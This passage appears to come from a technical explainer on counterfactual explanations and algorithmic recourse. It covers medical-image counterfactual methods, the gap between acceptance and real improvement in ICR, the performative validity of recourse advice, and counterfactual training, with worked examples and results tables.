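Suppose an X-ray classifier responds only to cloudiness in the left lung, but most of the sick patients in the data have cloudiness in both. An autoencoder trained on the same images may learn that the two lungs tend to be cloudy together. When the search changes the latent code to make the left lung cloudier, the decoder then makes the right lung cloudier too. The image looks realistic and the classifier confidently gives it the target class, but a radiologist would wrongly infer that the classifier had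 used both lungs.

One way to test for this is to randomise the classifier's weights, run the counterfactual search again and compare the new images with the originals. The same 2026 paper cites work by Adebayo and colleagues, who showed that an explanation method explains nothing about a model if randomising the model's weights leaves the method's output unchanged. The decoder would probably still produce something that looks like an X-ray, so only the differences between the two sets of images would be evidence about the classifier, not their realism.

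### Counterfactuals without an image generator

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues object that methods with a generator "explain one black-box model using another". In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, they argue that users of such methods cannot tell whether a change reflects the classifier, the generator's training or a quirk of the search. Their own method changes an image that the classifier labels healthy until the label becomes diseased:

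1. Beforehand, a program called ReX blanks out parts of each image that the classifier labels diseased. It finds a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce that label by itself. A stricter version also requires the label to change when those pixels are removed.
2. For a new image, the method finds the most similar diseased image and lists the brightness values of the pixels that ReX selected in it.
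3. It places a small rectangle on the new image, centred where the selected pixels were.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the closest value on the list and checks the classifier's answer after every step.
5. If the label never changes, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the label does change, it smooths the edges.

The method needs no training and always gives the same result for the same image. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, using existing classifiers. With the stricter ReX version, 85% of searches on the brain scans succeeded within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a scale designed to match how similar images look to people. On skin lesions, 67% succeeded within 0.48. Two types of image generator, a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network (GAN), succeeded more often on skin lesions when larger changes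 were allowed.

The GAN's results support the objection to generators. Every brain image it produced differed from its original, in pixel values, by at least as much as the most dissimilar 1% of pairs of scans in the dataset differ from each other. The images also resembled one another much more closely than the original scans did, which suggests that the GAN was turning every patient's scan into roughly the same picture. Kelly and colleagues add that a shortcut in the classifier may have made this worse.

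The comparison of distances favours their own method, because that method stops as soon as the label changes. Its link to medical evidence is also weaker than its name suggests, because it copies brightness values but not the shape they formed, so the altered patch need not look like a tumour. To find the important pixels, ReX has to run the classifier on partly blank images, which may never have appeared in its training data. Removing the generator makes it clearer where a change came from, but the method still depends on how the classifier behaves on images unlike real data.

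### A fever and a thermometer

A counterfactual can have none of these faults and still be bad advice. Suppose a clinic's model predicts infection from a thermometer reading. The clinic's records cover 100 infected patients, 90 of whom had a high reading, and 100 healthy patients, 10 of whom had a high reading. The model correctly learns that the probability of infection is 0.9 after a high reading and 0.1 after a normal one. For a patient with a reading of 39 °C, the counterfactual is a reading of 37 °C, which the model labels "not infected" with a probability of 0.9.

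The model is well calibrated on its data, many real healthy patients have this reading, and no generator was involved. But dipping the thermometer in iced water would change the prediction without curing the infection. Taking paracetamol would lower the fever itself, but it wouldn't cure the infection either.

Causal notation uses $do(\cdot)$ for setting a value by intervention, as opposed to observing it:

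$$P(\text{infected}\mid \text{reading}=37)=0.1$$
$$P(\text{infected}\mid do(\text{reading}=37),\ \text{earlier reading}=39)=0.9$$

The model estimates the probability in the top line, but the patient cares about the one below it. Collecting more records would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the difference between the two probabilities, so lowering the model's uncertainty cannot solve this problem.

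### Recommending changes that improve the outcome

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) use a similar example in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, in which a hospital admits only visitors whom a model considers unlikely to have Covid. A visitor could suppress a cough with cough drops and get in while still infected. They call a change in the prediction *acceptance* and a change in the real outcome *improvement*. An action that brings acceptance without improvement games the model.

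"Recourse" here means advice on how to reverse an unfavourable decision. König and colleagues compare three kinds:

| Method | What it looks for | What must be true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | The closest changed input | The model predicts the favourable class |
| Causal recourse | The least costly action | The model probably predicts the favourable class, after knock-on effects on other features |
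| ICR | The least costly action | The real outcome is probably favourable |

Causal recourse accounts for the fact that changing one feature can change others, but it still aims only at the prediction. ICR replaces that aim with a minimum probability of improvement:

$$\gamma(a)=P\big(Y^{\text{post}}=1\mid do(a),\,x^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $x^{\text{pre}}$ the person's current features and $Y^{\text{post}}$ the real outcome after the action, where 1 is favourable. ICR considers only actions that change causes of the outcome, such as vaccination.

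ICR can calculate $\gamma$ in two ways. With a complete causal model, it works out which unobserved circumstances would fit the person's current features, applies the action and computes the new outcome. With only a diagram of what causes what, it averages over people who share the features that the action doesn't affect. For vaccination, these might be people with the same postcode.

König and colleagues prove that, for this averaging version, when an action changes only causes of the outcome, an optimal model's average score after the action equals the group's actual probability of improvement. An average score of 0.9 then means a 90% chance of improvement. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome, and that the original data include people like those who have taken the action. The thermometer counterfactual fails because it changes the reading,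 which is an effect of infection rather than a cause.

The same link lets ICR guarantee acceptance. Let $t$ be the score above which the model accepts people, and $\eta$ the share of people it accepts after the action. Accepted people score at most 1 and the others at most $t$, so the average score $\gamma$ cannot exceed $\eta+(1-\eta)t$. Rearranging gives

$$\eta\ge\frac{\gamma-t}{1-t}$$

If an action has a 0.95 probability of leading to improvement and the threshold is 0.5, the model will accept at least 90% of the people who take it. At a probability of 0.75, that minimum falls to 50%.

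König and colleagues tested the three methods on two small artificial datasets and on two simulations that were more realistic, one of Covid screening and one of programmers' skills. Where people could easily game the model, ICR reliably led to improvement, while counterfactual explanations and causal recourse had improvement rates close to zero. In the programming simulation, these two methods recommended only changes to an applicant's profile on GitHub, a site for sharing code, whereas ICR recommended getting a degree or work experience.

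Following ICR's advice took more effort, but it nearly always led to the desired prediction from other models with similar accuracy. Advice from the other two methods was unlikely to do so. However, ICR had correct causal knowledge in the tests, which König and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available in practice.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also stop working because people take it. Suppose an employer's model uses GitHub activity as a sign of skill, and rejected applicants learn that more activity would get them an interview. Some use tools that post automatic updates every day. The activity soon stops indicating skill, and the next model gives it no weight. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) call advice performatively valid if a model retrained on data from people who followed it still accepts them.

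Earlier retraining tests don't cover this case. Even RobX's 100% survival on HELOC was measured on models trained without data from anyone who had acted on a counterfactual.

König, Fokkema and colleagues prove that advice stays valid if, once people's new features are known, knowing who followed the advice doesn't help predict the outcome. Assuming no hidden common causes, they find that this condition can fail in only two ways. The advice may change an effect of the outcome, as with GitHub activity, or an effect of the outcome may have influenced who received advice or what they were advised to do.

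Because of this second route, even advice to change a real cause can fail. In their example, half of all applicants have a degree. Whether someone is qualified also depends on an unobserved trait, autonomy, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are.

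The model therefore rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all earn a degree, only the 18% with an autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, whereas 55% of the original degree-holders were qualified. In a pool of 800 original applicants and 200 of these reapplicants, 600 people have a degree, and about 256 of them (43%) are qualified. A retrained model that requires a probability of at least 0.5 would reject all 600, including people whom the old model accepted.

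ICR's advice remains valid if we further assume that the unobserved influences change between applications, as the weather might. It also remains valid if we assume instead that a person's features carry the same information about those influences before and after the action, as they do in many simple linear models.

König, Fokkema and colleagues also simulated the effect of retraining on data in which a third of the people had followed the advice. They used five artificial settings and a model of college grades fitted to real admissions data. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for people who followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. For people who followed ICR, it didn't change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so although the results show that such advice can fail badly, they don't measure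 how often it does.

### Finding faults in the model

For some purposes, people need a description of the model. The thermometer counterfactual is poor advice for a patient, but it correctly shows the clinic that its model depends on the reading. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup separate advice from explanations that help someone contest a decision. In their example, an event refuses someone entry because a model associates their country of origin with a high Covid risk. The person can't change their country of origin, but learning that a different one would have lowered the predicted risk gives them grounds to object. TraCE was useful in the same way when it revealed the word planted in chest X-rays.

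Looking for faults also changes what makes a counterfactual good. If a small mark with no medical meaning changes the classifier's label from "healthy" to "diseased", Kelly and colleagues want an audit to expose it. A generator that can draw only realistic disease might never show that mark. They would rather have an image that changes the label and stays close to the original than a more realistic one that is further away.

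This defence doesn't help methods whose generator adds details of its own, because an auditor needs to know which changes the classifier responded to. It also gives little support to very distant counterfactuals. A point far outside the data that receives 99.9% confidence shows a fault, but nearly every ReLU network has the same fault, so the auditor learns little about the model being audited.

People can also misread a counterfactual that describes the model accurately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical loan applicant who makes the suggested change. She assumes that the counterfactual would still hold if her income rose further, or if she were two years older when she reapplied. Neither is guaranteed for a complex model. In the earlier one-input network, for example, the prediction changed back as the input kept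 rising.

### Teaching the model plausible explanations

Another response is to change the model until a faithful description of it is also realistic. This is the aim of counterfactual training, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues that modestly reduced the distance between counterfactuals and real data in the results described earlier. In outline, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\text{classification loss}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\big[E(x^+)-E(x')\big]+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,\text{adversarial loss}+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\big[E(x^+)^2+E(x')^2\big]$$

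where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x'$ is a finished counterfactual and $x^+$ a real example of the target class. As in ECCCo, the energy $E$ is minus the logit of the target class. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The program picks some training examples and gives each one a random target class.
2. It searches for a counterfactual for each, using the network as it currently stands.
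3. It pairs each finished counterfactual with a real example of the target class.
4. It keeps an early, barely changed version from each search as an adversarial example.
5. It updates the network's weights to lower the whole objective.

Suppose the target logit is 5 for a counterfactual and 3 for the real example. Their energies are −5 and −3, so the term in the first pair of brackets is 2. Training lowers this term by reducing the counterfactual's logit and raising the real example's. The network becomes less responsive to whatever unrealistic change the search had used. As the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples, these two effects increasingly cancel out. The squared energies keep the logits from growing without limit.

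The method can also protect features that people cannot change. If the program pairs a 30-year-old's counterfactual with a real borrower aged 50, it sets the borrower's age to 30 before comparing them. The method then penalises the network only for unrealistic values in the other features, so the network should come to rely on those instead. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier under simplifying assumptions about the data.

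The table compares counterfactual training with ordinary training on the five real datasets. "Mismatch" measures how much the counterfactuals as a group differ from real target-class data. "Cost" is the distance to a valid counterfactual when the search cannot change the protected features (age in the tabular data, and the top and bottom rows of pixels in MNIST). The last two columns show the share of searches that reached the target class when every feature could change.

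| Dataset | Mismatch | Cost | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | −34% | −4% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
| California Housing | −63% | −44% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit-card default | −50% | +18% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −25% | −66% | 100% | 94% |
| MNIST | +70% (not significant) | +35% | 100% | 100% |

The mismatch fell significantly on all four tabular datasets, but the first two columns include only valid counterfactuals. On Adult Income and the credit-card data, about three in ten searches failed after counterfactual training. If those were the hardest cases, leaving them out would make the results look better. Altmeyer and colleagues reply that longer searches would succeed more often, and that the method is supposed to remove easy but meaningless solutions.

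Protecting age cut the network's measured sensitivity to age from 0.20 to zero on the credit-card data, but on Give Me Some Credit sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71, even though counterfactuals there required much smaller changes. The researchers suggest that the data may have violated their assumptions, or that their sensitivity measure didn't suit this dataset.

The trained networks were much harder to fool with adversarial examples. Their accuracy on ordinary test data was mostly unaffected, except on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where it fell substantially. The comparison with real examples and the adversarial loss each helped when used alone, but the full objective gave the most consistent results.

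Training worked best with counterfactuals from ECCCo. Those from REVISE brought smaller gains and were more likely to make plausibility worse, which would be expected if REVISE's autoencoder masked faults in the network that training needed to remove. A confidence threshold of 0.5 during training generally worked best, because stricter thresholds were hard to reach on difficult datasets.

Altmeyer and colleagues note that counterfactual training takes longer than ordinary training, although applying it only in the second half of training also helped. Like TraCE, counterfactual training explains the newly trained model, not one already in use. Protected features may also have proxies, so a network that ignores age could still respond to a closely related feature.

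Counterfactual training would not correct the clinic's model. A normal thermometer reading is realistic for a healthy patient, so comparing the counterfactual with real examples would not reveal the error. The clinic could list the reading as a protected feature, which should make the model rely on it less, but the clinic would first have to know that the reading is an effect of infection. The model could also become less accurate, because symptoms are often among the best predictors of disease.
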